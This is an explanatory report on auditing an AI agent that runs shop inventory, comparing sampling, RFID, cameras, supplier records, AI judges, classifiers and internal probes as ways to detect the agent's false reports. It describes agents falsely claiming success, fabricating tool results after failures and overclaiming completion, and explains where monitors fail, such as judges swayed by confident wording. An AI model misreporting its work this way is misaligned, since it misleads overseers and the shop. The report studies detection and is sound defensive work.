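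Sampling measures the error rate but corrects only the entries checked. With 20 random checks among 400 actions, about 95% of the false entries stay in the record. This may be why only one of GAO's 12 sites sampled instead of counting everything, and it did so only for a small part of its stock, after several years of highly accurate cycle counts. A shop can count a skipped shelf next week, but an unchecked delivery may be impossible to confirm by then.

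## Checking the world with sensors and independent evidence

If staff can check only 20 of an agent's 400 actions a day, sensors could cover many of the other 380, because each extra reading costs almost nothing once a camera or radio reader is installed. But a sensor's output is another record that can be wrong.

### Radio tags

A radio (RFID) tag is a chip with an antenna that sends back an identity number when a reader sends out radio waves. The reader doesn't need a clear view of the tag, so an employee can scan a whole rack of clothes in seconds. Companies tag pallets, cases or single items. A tag on a case of 24 cans shows where the case is, but once someone has opened the case, it no longer shows where the cans are.

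*RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (Hardgrave, Aloysius and Goyal, 2010) tested RFID tags on cases of goods at a large American retailer. Each store had readers at the receiving door, at the door between the back room and the shop floor, and at the machine that crushes empty boxes. Software compared the readings with the stock record. If the record showed 11 units but a case of 24 had come in and not yet gone out to the shop floor, the record had to be too low, so the software changed it. If the record showed 13 units and a case of 12 was in the back room, the record could be right, with one unit left on the shelf. The software left the record alone and prompted staff to refill the shelf.

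The first trial covered air fresheners, candles and similar products in 13 stores, where an outside firm counted them every day for 23 weeks. All 13 stores had readers, but only eight used them to correct records, and only records that were too low. Among the products the software corrected, the average error fell from 7.1 units to 5.3, or 26%. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement because it leaves out every wrong record the software failed to detect. Across all products in the category, the average error fell by about 1.25 units instead of 1.9.

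The error also kept shrinking after the correction. Hardgrave and colleagues suspect that staff were making fewer mistakes, since they changed records by hand 41% less often. For example, an employee who can't find a product may set its record to zero while a full case sits in the back room.

The second trial compared 31 stores that used the system with 31 that did not. It covered five categories and errors in both directions, with one count before the system started and another about seven weeks after.

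| Category | Change in average error without the system (units) | Change with the system (units) | Advantage of the system (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby formula | +0.9 | −2.0 | 2.9 |
| Air fresheners | −1.1 | −2.7 | 1.6 |
| Floor care | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quick cleaners | +1.7 | +1.3 | 0.4 |
| Self-assembly furniture | −0.1 | +0.2 | none (not significant) |

Hardgrave and colleagues report these as improvements of 17% to 82% in four categories and none in furniture. But the records for quick cleaners got worse in both groups, so the improvement in that category means a slower decline. The system helped most with small, fast-selling products, whose records also go wrong the most.

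RFID tags on individual items can track goods onto the shelf. Goyal, Hardgrave and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of RFID in backroom and sales floor inventory management*, ran three field experiments with two large retailers. Item tags reduced record errors and stockouts, most of all for products stored mainly on the shop floor. Record accuracy did not improve significantly for products stored mainly in the back room. Tagging every item may therefore help little in the back room, where stock is most likely to go unnoticed when the record understates it.

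The industry's own figures are higher. According to RFID Journal's *Project Zipper Finds Order Accuracy Jumps to Nearly 100 Percent With RFID*, the RFID Lab at Auburn University puts store records at about 63% accurate without tags and 95% with them. RFID Journal also reported that tags cut counting time by 96% in a 2009 trial on jeans at Bloomingdale's, which would reduce a 25-hour count to one hour. The time saved may matter more than the accuracy of any single count, because the store can count more often. RetailWire's *Is RFID reinventing retail selling floors* describes a sports retailer that uses tags to update store stock every week and reported a 20% improvement in accuracy at 70 stores. In 2025, the clothing chain Old Navy announced a system that locates items on the shop floor and in the back room at any moment.

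Radio tags work well on clothes but less well on cans and bottles, where readers miss many tags because metal reflects radio waves and water absorbs them. Readers also pick up tags they shouldn't, such as those on the far side of a thin wall. If a thief tears the tag off a shirt and leaves it behind, the inventory still lists the shirt as in stock.

Even a low miss rate causes trouble when the software copies the reading into the record. Suppose a reader detects each tag with a probability of 98%, and a rack holds 30 shirts. The chance of detecting all 30 is

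$$0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$$

so nearly half of such racks would come up at least one shirt short. If the misses were random, a second sweep would almost solve this: combining the two would find all 30 shirts about 99% of the time. But a tag pressed against a metal rail will probably fail to answer both times. Repeating a measurement only removes errors that vary between attempts.

### Cameras, robots, drones and scales

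A camera needs nothing attached to the product. The supermarket chain Morrisons installed more than 200,000 small shelf cameras in 498 British stores in eight months, roughly 400 per store, according to The Grocer's *Winner* (2025). The cameras alert staff to gaps and can trigger orders, and availability rose by more than two percentage points. The source is an award announcement with no mention of comparison stores, so some of the rise may have other causes.

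According to DESIblitz, a British news site, the software labels what the cameras photograph as out of stock, low stock, wrong layout or restocked. These labels describe the front of a shelf, so one row of cans with nothing behind it can look like a full shelf. The cameras also can't see the back room. At Asda, another British supermarket, a five-store pilot uses cameras on poles at the ends of aisles. DESIblitz reported that each camera photographs about eight feet of the shelf opposite once an hour. If a shelf empties just after one photograph and is refilled before the next, it will appear to have been full throughout.

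Morrisons' system can also miss stock when the record is wrong. The company's productivity director told The Grocer that it doesn't send an employee to a gap if the stock record shows zero. That saves wasted trips when the record is right. But if 36 cans are in the back room and the record shows none, the camera independently detects the empty shelf, yet the software relies on the faulty record and sends nobody to search. Retailers in the ECR report described employees making the same mistake.

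Cameras can also change what people do. In *Let Artificial Intelligence Be Your Shelf Watchdog*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2023) worked with a manufacturer that used image recognition to check how shops displayed its products. Sales rose, partly because retailers followed their agreements more closely, and some of the gain lasted after the monitoring stopped. The gain came from independent shops, not chains. The increase in sales therefore measures the value of monitoring people who might otherwise not comply, and doesn't show how accurate the cameras were.

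A robot carries its camera along the aisles, so one machine can cover a whole store, but it photographs each shelf only when it passes. Walmart dropped its robots after finding that employees could keep shelves stocked more cheaply, according to RetailWire's *Will shelf scanning robots put an end to out-of-stocks?*. Simbe's *Leading North American Grocer Links Better On-Shelf Availability to $640K* compares eight stores that used the company's Tally robot with eight similar stores and attributes $640,000 a month in extra sales to better availability. The control stores strengthen the evidence, although Simbe sells the robot. ShelfOptix, a service that Robotics & Automation News (2025) covered at its launch, moves folding robots from store to store and has more than 15,000 field workers to deal with what they find. Its pilots include one with Southeastern Grocers, a US supermarket group, according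 to Rocking Robots' *Robots to monitor retail shelves*.

Software still has to turn the photographs into a list of products, and it may use the old record to do so. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes a robot system that photographs library shelves and uses the library's catalogue to suggest which books might be in each picture. The paper warns that the catalogue alone can't label the books, since readers borrow them and staff move them. Using the catalogue is a sensible way to read a worn spine, but it also biases the result towards the catalogue. A misplaced book won't be among the candidates for that shelf, and the software could mistake it for one that is. A system that looks for errors in a record should be able to report something the record doesn't contain.

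In warehouses with high racks, a drone can do the same job without a ladder. It flies along the aisles when nobody is working, reads the barcode on each pallet and compares the pallet's location with the record. This finds misplaced pallets and locations that are unexpectedly empty. However, the label stays the same when someone takes half the cartons, so a drone that only reads labels will report that a half-empty pallet matches the record.

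Weight sensors have nearly the opposite strengths to cameras. If a full can weighs 450 grams, a shelf with 30 cans carries 13.5 kg, and the measured weight drops by 900 grams within seconds if a thief takes two. The sensor also counts cans hidden at the back. But it can't tell beans from chickpeas in cans of the same weight, and it may count a bottle of shampoo left among the beans as an extra can. A camera would detect the shampoo. Using both catches more discrepancies than using either alone, because they fail in different ways.

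### When nothing remains to count

A sensor can't measure afterwards whether somebody checked a fridge at noon yesterday, and a written log of the check can be unreliable. Operators at nuclear plants walk fixed rounds, inspect equipment and note the results. On 1 March 1992, a supervisor at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the computer records of the card-operated doors. The operator had marked areas "SAT", for satisfactory, without entering them, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992).

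Similar checks turned up false entries at the Millstone and Oyster Creek plants but none at Haddam Neck. The commission then had inspectors look into the problem nationwide. Its follow-up letter, *Verification of Plant Records* (1993), reports at least one mismatch between door records and logs at each of about 30 sites. Some sites checked many more logs than others, so the site count doesn't give an error rate, but it does show that the problem wasn't limited to a few dishonest people at one plant.

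Dishonesty was not the only cause. Some operators thought their signature meant only that *somebody* had done the round. When a shift included two rounds, operators tended to do the first carefully and the second less so. At one plant, nobody could have completed the rounds in the time allowed, because operators had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing. A perfect log from an impossible schedule is grounds for suspicion, whether a person or an agent wrote it. If an agent records that a 40-minute cleaning job ended three minutes after the cleaner received it, the timestamps alone are reason to doubt the record.

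Door records don't show what someone did inside a room. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia failed to follow the procedure for testing part of the reactor's shutdown system and made up the data for the form. Exposing them would have required the instrument's own readings, because evidence that they had been in the room would not have revealed the false data.

The problem recurred after every plant had received the warnings of 1992 and 1993. The Federal Register (2020) describes a case in which the commission concluded that four operators had deliberately skipped rounds over several months in 2017.

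Clockmakers had addressed the same problem with night watchmen much earlier. The watchman carried a clock, and each place he had to inspect had its own key fixed there. He could record a visit only by turning that key in the clock, which marked a moving sheet of paper, as Museums Victoria explains in its notes on an English clock from about 1940. The *Watchman's Time Clock* in Oxford's History of Science Museum, from about 1930, has six pins, one for each key, and a paper disc that turns once every 12 hours. The position of a hole on the disc shows the time of the visit, and the pin that made it shows the place.

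This was better than a logbook because the watchman had to go to the key to make the record and could not write it from his chair. People still found ways round it. One watchman could carry two clocks along a single route while his colleague slept, which left the other route without a patrol. According to an American patent, *Watchman's clock*, fire insurers therefore required a large variety of keys, so that one man's keys would not work in another's clock. Even then, the disc proved only that someone had carried the clock to the spot, and that person might have walked past a smouldering bin on the way.

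A shop could do this today by putting a chip beside each fridge that an employee has to touch with a handheld device. A printed code would be weaker, because anyone can photograph it and scan the picture from home. A chip that gives a new answer each time is harder to copy. To check temperature, the shop can skip the visit and put a recording thermometer in the fridge. For *Vaccines for Children Program*, inspectors from the US health department's oversight office (HHS OIG) visited 45 clinics and other vaccine providers and independently recorded the temperatures of their fridges and freezers for two weeks. HHS OIG notes that the programme had 44,000 providers at the time, so the sample was small, but the inspectors got a continuous record from each provider they visited to compare with the provider's own.

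The thermometer replaces an event that leaves no trace with a state that can be measured all day. Where such measurement is impossible, somebody must plan beforehand to collect evidence at the moment of the action. The agent in the invented example would need to list the actions that leave no trace (fridge checks, cleaning, safety inspections) and give each one a "key" that only a person on the spot can turn.

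### Reading back the database

Many of an agent's actions change only a database, and the easiest way to check these is to read the new state back after each call. In August 2026, Mansoor and colleagues measured how much this helps when tools return misleading results. They ran an agent 300 times on the customer and invoice tasks in a simulated business and made the tools fail at random in four ways. At the highest setting, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the action had gone through. One version of the agent retried after an error, while the other queried the database first and retried only if the change was missing.

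| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate action, plain retry | Runs with a duplicate action, check first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

On the customer task at the highest setting, the agent that checked first also succeeded in every run, while the other agent succeeded in 64%. Each figure is based on 25 runs, and two of the six reductions (the customer task at the low and medium settings) fall just short of statistical significance.

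The comparison changes two things at once, because the agent that checked first also attached an idempotency key to each request, while the plain agent was told not to. An idempotency key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. A smaller test helps to separate the effect of checking from that of retrying. An agent that checked and never retried completed about 80% of its tasks, one that checked and then retried completed 72%, and one that retried without checking completed 58%. The difference between the first two may be due to chance, but checking clearly helped more than retrying.

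Duplicates remained in a fifth of the runs at the highest setting, probably because the database was slow to show some changes and the check therefore reported finished actions as missing. The wrapper around the tools allows for this delay with a third answer, "unknown", which makes it wait and check again. The duplicates also occurred in runs that counted as successes. The final state can look right even when the agent did something twice, so a read-back should count the events as well as test the result.

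The accuracy of a read-back also depends on what performs it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents handle email, calendars and shopping in a simulated phone, compares two automatic judges on 450 hand-labelled runs. When a language model judged the runs alone, only 53% of those it passed were correct. The benchmark's own verifier compares every change the agent made with a list of required changes that people wrote in advance. It checks identifiers exactly, checks order and timing by rule, and leaves only flexible text to a language model. Of the runs it passed, 99% were correct. Newer models may well judge better, but a shop doesn't need one to check simple actions, because a database query can confirm whether an order for 48 cans exists under a given number.

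Neither check can show whether the cans reached the shelf.

### Orders, delivery notes and invoices

Before paying a supplier, accounts departments compare their order and their record of what arrived with the invoice, which comes from outside the business. Accountants call this three-way matching. If a shop ordered 48 cans, received 46 and got an invoice for 48, it pays for 46 or asks for the other two.

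For an agent, this would catch several false reports that no internal check can. If the agent records an order but never sends it, the supplier issues no confirmation or invoice. If the agent records a delivery because it was due on Wednesday, but the goods never left the depot, there is no invoice either. Matching normally starts when an invoice arrives, so somebody has to look for these missing documents.

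Three matching documents may not come from three independent sources. If the agent writes the order and also enters the goods as received, two of the three come from the agent. The delivery note and invoice may both come from the supplier's order system, so neither will change if a packer leaves out two cans. The check then depends on the person who receives the goods opening the boxes and counting. If a clerk copies the delivery note into the receiving record instead, the documents will match even though nobody has counted the goods.

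Checking records against independent evidence can also raise more alarms than anyone has time to investigate. Auburn's RFID Lab and GS1 US, an organisation that promotes standards for tags and barcodes, studied shipments from brands to five retailers and found data errors in 69% of orders where nobody used tags, according to Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Line item RFID to increase supply chain efficiency*. With tags on every item, they put order accuracy at up to 99.9%. One wrong line makes the whole order count as wrong, so even a low error rate per line can produce a high error rate per order. If an order has 100 lines and each has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, about 70% of orders will contain an error. An auditor looking for deliveries that an agent invented would do better to sort the mismatches and start with those where a whole delivery has no counterpart.

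### Robots that judge their own work

A robot that refills a shelf can photograph the result, and a vision model can check whether the cans are there. A can that has fallen behind the shelf won't appear in the photo. This check is better than counting each arm movement as a success, which is the weakness that *RUIBench* exposed.

The robot often uses the same camera and model to act and to judge the result, so if it mistook chickpeas for beans when it picked them up, it will probably mistake them again when it inspects the shelf. Its arm may also block the view. A fixed camera, a different model and a question that doesn't reveal the expected answer, as in a blind count, would each remove one shared source of error. The *Gaia2* figures are a reason not to skip this step because they show that a model's verdict of success can be wrong nearly half the time, although they come from judging text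 and software actions.

### Could one fault have produced both?

An auditor can ask whether the same fault could have produced both the agent's report and the evidence that seems to confirm it. The answer depends on the fault, so a source that is independent in one case can be worthless in another. The table applies this question to the refill of 24 cans.

| Evidence | Can expose | Would be wrong together with the report if |
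|---|---|---|
| Reading the database again | a missing call or a half-finished update | the employee confirmed without moving the cans |
| A second agent that reads the log | an error message that the first agent ignored | the log itself contains a false confirmation |
| A photo from the employee | a forgotten refill | the employee sends yesterday's photo |
| A shelf camera | cans still in the back room | the employee filled only the front row |
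| A weight sensor | a missing back row | the employee shelved chickpeas of the same weight |
| A blind count by someone else | all of the above | the counter works from a copy of the agent's report after all |

Evidence can also lose its independence before it reaches the auditor. If the agent fetches the camera image, interprets it and writes "shelf full" in its report, the auditor is again relying on the agent's account. The image should go straight to storage that the agent can't change.

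Shared faults quickly come to matter more than the quality of the sensor. Let $m$ be the chance that a sensor misses a false report when nothing connects the two, and let $c$ be the share of false reports in which the fault also deceives the sensor. The share that escapes is

$$c + (1-c)\,m$$

Suppose the agent reports 400 actions a day, eight of them (2%) falsely, and the sensor misses 5% of false reports. If the agent and sensor share no faults, 0.4 false reports a day go undetected, or about two in a five-day week. If a quarter of the false reports involve a shared fault, the sensor misses all of those, and the total rises to 2.3 a day. A sensor with a 1% miss rate would lower that only to 2.1. Moving the camera or asking a different person could lower it much more by removing the shared fault.

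Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. It is hard to estimate $c$ by reasoning alone, but a shop can measure it by planting faults. Once a week, a manager could ask an employee to confirm a refill but leave the cans in the back room, or to log a fridge check without going near the fridge, then see whether anything raises an alarm.

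## Finding gaps from the records alone

Counts, cameras and tags cost money for each shelf they cover, but software can search every shelf's records each night for almost nothing. It can look for entries that cannot be true, and for events that should have followed a true entry but never did.

### Entries that cannot be true

A shelf cannot hold minus two cans, so a negative stock figure must be wrong. The record is too low, perhaps because nobody entered a delivery, or because a cashier scanned beans when the customer was buying chickpeas. This check can't catch a record that is too high, because a record of 12 cans for an empty shelf looks like any other record of 12 cans.

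Entries that look normal individually can be impossible in combination. An agent might record a refill of 24 cans from a back room that held 10, or the disposal of six salads that had sold out the day before. The same employee might confirm refills in two shops 20 km apart within five minutes. In each case at least one entry must be wrong, but the software can't tell which.

*AgentLTL* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's tool calls by checking the log against formal rules of procedure. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a similar checker on 300 faulty runs from a simulated customer support desk, each made by inserting one fault into a correct run. Its eight rules caught all 200 faults of four types, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. They missed the other 100 because no rule covered them. In those runs, the agent either repeated a lookup instead of reading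 the refund policy or added an invented promise to its reply.

Mohammadi then tried a rule that required the steps in a fixed order. It caught all 50 of the wrong lookups and flagged no correct runs. But when a real agent did the work, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed. A shop with equally strict rules could spend most of its time checking alarms about ordinary work.

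### When sales stop

If a shelf has beans on it, customers should buy some, so a long run of days without a sale is evidence that the shelf is empty. This evidence is stronger for products that normally sell faster.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shelf is empty, and the product sells one unit a day on average when it is in stock. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for customers who arrive independently at a steady rate, a stocked shelf sells nothing on a given day with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The probability of selling nothing for $n$ days is $e^{-n}$. An empty shelf always sells nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the shelf is empty after $n$ days without a sale is

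$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-n}}$$

| Days without a sale | Chance that the shelf is empty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 89% |

For a product that sells once every five days, four days without a sale raise the chance only from 5% to 10%, and 20 days without a sale raise it to 74%.

In *Fixing Phantom Stockouts*, Chen (2021) worked out when a shop should act on this evidence. In the model, a product's entire stock has a fixed probability of vanishing unnoticed in each period. The best policy is to inspect the shelf once the number of consecutive periods without a sale since the last inspection passes a threshold. The shop can otherwise order as if stock never vanished. In simulations, the same rule worked well when stock disappeared in other ways.

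The threshold depends on what a visit costs and what it could save. Suppose a visit costs 50p in employee time, and refilling an empty shelf brings in £2 of profit the shop would otherwise lose. A visit is then worthwhile once the chance of an empty shelf exceeds 25%, which in the table happens after two days. If refilling brings in only 60p, the chance must exceed 83%, which takes five days.

The table assumes that the shelf was either empty or stocked for the whole run, but it could also have emptied partway through. *Fixing shelf out-of-stock with signals in point-of-sale data* (Chuang, 2017) models this with a fixed chance that a stocked shelf empties each day. If that chance is 1%, on top of the original 5%, the figure after four days rises from 74% to 79%. Chuang's formula gives only 4% with these inputs because it multiplies the two chances instead of adding them. That seems far too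 low for a product that normally sells every day.

DeHoratius and colleagues describe a field test of a zero-sales rule, in which Chuang, Oliva and Liu sent auditors to stores whenever a product had gone a set number of days without a sale. The test covered four products in 60 stores over 12 weeks, and according to Chuang, the audits reduced the number of empty shelves. The rule did poorly in the count at dm, where the daily lists had probably already caught most such cases.

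Like zero-balance walks, these rules find only empty shelves. They also depend on a good sales forecast. If snow keeps customers at home, every product looks suspicious, so the software should compare each product with the rest of the shop. If the forecast learns from recent sales, it falls towards zero as an empty shelf sells nothing week after week, and the lack of sales starts to look normal. The software should therefore use a forecast from before the sales stopped.

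### A record made of probabilities

An ordinary stock record gives one number. In *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate*, DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage (2008) replace it with a "Bayesian inventory record", which gives a probability for every number of units the shop might have. Each day the software adds deliveries, subtracts sales, allows for unseen losses and gains, and uses the day's sales to update the probability of each stock level.

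Suppose the ordinary record shows two cans of an unusual soup, and customers want one a day on average. The table shows how one day's sales change the probabilities. It leaves out theft to keep the arithmetic short.

| Cans on the shelf | Morning | Evening, if nothing sold | Evening, if one can sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 0% |

A day without a sale makes an empty shelf more likely. The sale of one can proves that the shelf was not empty in the morning, but that can may have been the last one. The ordinary record would now show one can, while the Bayesian record gives a one in three chance that the shelf is empty.

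Tracking the probability of each stock level helps prevent freezing. As days pass without a sale, the probability of zero stock grows until the software orders more, even if nobody has checked the shelf. In simulations, DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage found that ordering this way recovered much of the money that inaccurate records would have cost. Using the probabilities to decide what to count also worked significantly better than zero-balance walks.

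The method needs a lot of data to estimate demand and how often stock goes missing. At dm, DeHoratius and colleagues used the company's sales forecasts and the results of past counts. A simpler rule may be enough in some shops. In *Inventory Auditing and Replenishment Using Point-of-Sales Data* (2014), Bassamboo, Moreno and Stamatopoulos calculated the best possible schedule of checks and orders for products with phantom stock. A simple threshold based on the service level (how reliably customers find the product in stock) did about as well. However, they assume that the shop knows its stock exactly after every delivery, which is true only if someone looks at the shelf while filling it.

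The Bayesian record also assumes that staff record deliveries accurately. A false entry by an agent breaks this assumption. In the five-day example, the shop had four cans of beans left on Wednesday when the agent added 48 to the recorded stock without having ordered them. A Bayesian record would have added 48 to every possible stock level, so it would have given an empty shelf a probability near zero.

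The remedy is to treat the delivery itself as uncertain. Suppose the software starts with a 2% chance that any delivery the agent enters is false. On Thursday the shop sells four cans, although it normally sells 12. If the delivery was real, the shop had 52 cans in stock, and the chance of selling exactly four was about 0.5%. If it was false, the shop had only four cans, and the chance was almost 100%, because the shop sells out whenever customers want at least four. Thursday's sales therefore raise the chance that the delivery was false from 2% to 79%. After a Friday without any sales, the delivery is almost certainly false, and someone could phone the supplier before the weekend.

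Allowing for false entries makes the mathematics harder. *Inventory Systems with Record Inaccuracy* (Chehrazi, 2025) compares unseen losses with transaction errors, which change the record but not the stock. Transaction errors contribute a great deal to uncertainty about what is on the shelf, contrary to what earlier researchers had supposed. The software also can no longer summarise the past in a few numbers, because with these errors the probabilities depend on the whole history. Chehrazi offers an approximation that keeps the calculation manageable. An agent's false entries are transaction errors, so a shop that relies on an agent may need a model that allows for them even if it has little theft.

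### When a supplier doesn't reply

Someone can also test a reorder before the goods are due. Suppose 2% of the reorders that the agent records are false, and the supplier confirms 95% of real orders within a day. If no confirmation has arrived after a day, the chance that the reorder is false is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 29\%$$

Out of 1,000 recorded reorders, 20 are false and get no confirmation. Another 49 are real but also get no confirmation. An employee who phones about all 69 unconfirmed reorders will find all 20 false ones, whereas phoning about 69 reorders chosen at random would find one or two.

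This works only because the supplier is reliable. If the supplier confirmed just half of real orders, 490 would go unconfirmed, and a missing reply would raise the chance of a false reorder only from 2% to 4%. A shop can improve its checks without buying equipment by asking suppliers to confirm every order. The confirmations should go to an inbox the agent can't edit.

If 90% of real orders arrive on the promised day and this one doesn't, the chance that the reorder was false rises from 29% to 80%. This assumes that a real order's late confirmation and late delivery have separate causes. If the supplier's computers are down, that fault could cause both delays, and the chance would be lower than 80%.

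Some actions have no such consequence. Nobody writes back after a fridge check, and food from a fridge that nobody checked usually sells as normal.

### AI judges and simple classifiers

Software can also read the agent's messages and tool-call log to estimate whether its report is false. A common method is to give the whole run to another AI model, called a judge, and ask whether the agent completed the task.

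Researchers often measure these monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the source of the false-success rates for tau2-bench, also tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on that benchmark's customer-service runs. The study tried five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a request to go through the run step by step. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's last message. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen.

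Much simpler programs did better. These classifiers count the words and word pairs in a run and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training examples. They take about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

In the study's hypothetical example, a company's staff review the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier would catch 72% of false successes, and half of its flags would be false alarms. The best judge would catch 13%. This comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because false successes made up about 7% of the runs given to the classifier and 45% of those given to the judge. At that 45% rate, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs.

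A fairer comparison uses the share of each kind of run that each monitor flagged, and the classifier was still much better by that measure. From the published figures, the classifier flagged 72% of false successes and about 5% of genuine ones, while the judge flagged 13% and about 8%.

However, the 72% is probably too high for unfamiliar tasks. It fits an easier test, in which the classifier had trained on other runs of the same tasks and scored 0.94. At a score of 0.83, a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped score distributions gives about 45% instead, with two thirds of the flags false.

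### Why confident wording misled the judges

An agent that falsely reports success usually sounds confident, and the judges treated that confidence as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. In a comparison limited to failed runs, the tested judges rated the honest failures as less complete in 70–82% of pairs, although a perfect judge would have found both kinds equally incomplete. This bias also fits Sonnet's improvement when the last message was missing.

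The classifiers instead learned to treat these phrases as a warning sign. This may be partly because the study labelled false successes by searching for similar phrases. But a classifier that wasn't given the last message did almost as well as one given only that message (0.92 compared with 0.93, on the easier test), so the rest of the run also contains evidence.

The study also reports that on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, judges scored at most 0.54 and classifiers scored 0.95. These scores are of little use to an auditor, who needs to know whether a reported "success" is true. Every run in that comparison had failed, and the monitors had to separate agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which an auditor can read directly from the agent's status. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete and scored 0.5.

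### Moving a monitor to a new shop

Classifiers transfer poorly between kinds of work. One trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, scored 0.66–0.70, little better than the best judge. It had learned the vocabulary of flights or parcels as well as the signs of false success. Classifiers transferred much better between AI models, averaging about 0.9 on runs from models left out of their training data.

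Adding 100 labelled examples of false success and 100 of honest failure from the new kind of work brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83, but a more complex one got worse. In the invented example, the group of shops would need about 250 days to collect 100 false reports if 2% of reports were false and staff checked 20 random actions a day. Planting faults would be quicker, but planted faults may not resemble the agent's own.

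The judges in the study are old, and newer ones are better at a related task. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 web-agent runs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. GPT-5.6 and a Claude Opus model both scored about 0.92–0.93. But this test covers success in general, and two thirds of the runs had failed, some perhaps in obvious ways. The tau2-bench test is harder because every failure in it ends with a claim of success. Newer judges have not been run on that kind of test, so their scores on false success are unknown.

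### Giving the monitor something to check

A monitor's instructions can matter as much as the model it uses. In Mohammadi's support desk, the monitor was a fairly small model that at first received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For fault types that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish the two.

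When the same model was then shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it rarely compared the reply with the log. Mohammadi had used four invented promises, and the model caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts. It would probably have missed an agent that followed every step and then promised a delivery nobody had arranged. The test is also easier than real work, because each run had at most one fault and the desk had a written procedure.

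Ordinary code can make some of these comparisons. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, first asked an AI monitor whether each final answer was invented. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They then had code look for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculate any totals, leaving only the remaining checks to an AI model. Together with a monitor that stepped in after errors, this reduced invented answers from 17.3% of runs to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

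The checking code can still pass a wrong answer when the tool's result is incomplete. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up to $32,000 instead of $48,750. Recalculating the total from the same rows gives $32,000 again. Truncated results caused invented answers in 38% of the runs where the researchers introduced them, more than any other fault. In a shop, a supplier's system might list only the first page of open orders, and the agent and the checking code would both miss the rest.

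The agent's instructions can also make its log easier to search. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases after a tool failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions that named a status for failed tools reduced the rate roughly tenfold. The agents then wrote that status in their answers, where a simple text search could find it.

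AI developers have begun to check their own models for false reports. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on false claims of completion and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from other agents without verifying them.

### Looking inside the model

A language model produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers as it works. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from these numbers whether the model is about to make a false report. Two studies from October 2026 tried this with agents.

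*MCAIR* (Xu, Song et al., 2026) collected 3,210 runs from three small open models. In some tasks, the agent had to use a file or web page that was missing, unreadable or irrelevant. An agent that admitted this counted as faithful, and one that claimed to have done the task as instructed did not. A probe that combined numbers from the first step, the last step and a few steps just before the last scored 0.91–0.93, compared with 0.83–0.84 for the best AI judge.

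Some of this score may come from recognising impossible tasks. All the false reports came from such tasks, while most of the faithful runs came from tasks that worked. A probe that only distinguished the two kinds of task would score about 0.82 on the whole collection. The actual probe scored higher, so it probably also detected something about the report itself. The judges scored barely above 0.82.

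Xu and colleagues also used the probe during the run. When the estimated risk passed 50%, software prompted the agent to review its evidence. Under the standard instructions, this reduced false reports by one model, Qwen3-8B, from 81% of runs to 20%. Asking the agent to be honest, without a probe, reduced them to 33%, and using both reduced them to 10%. A shop that can't access its model's internals could therefore get much of the reduction from better instructions.

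Most shops rent a model from a company that doesn't reveal the model's internal numbers. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, got around this by feeding transcripts of other models' runs into an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and attaching the probe to that. They wanted to detect cases such as one where an agent failed to return an Amazon purchase, made up the tool results and return numbers, and reported success.

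For explicit false claims like this one, the probe scored 0.979, but when the alarm was set to go off on 2% of honest turns, it caught only 57% of the runs with false claims. At 1%, it caught 19%. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower that figure. The test also had only 37 runs with false claims, and an AI judge supplied the labels, so the probe may have learned to repeat the judge's mistakes.

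### False reports that leave no sign

What the records can reveal depends on where the action failed.

| What went wrong | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|
| The agent reported a refill without calling a tool | The log has no matching call |
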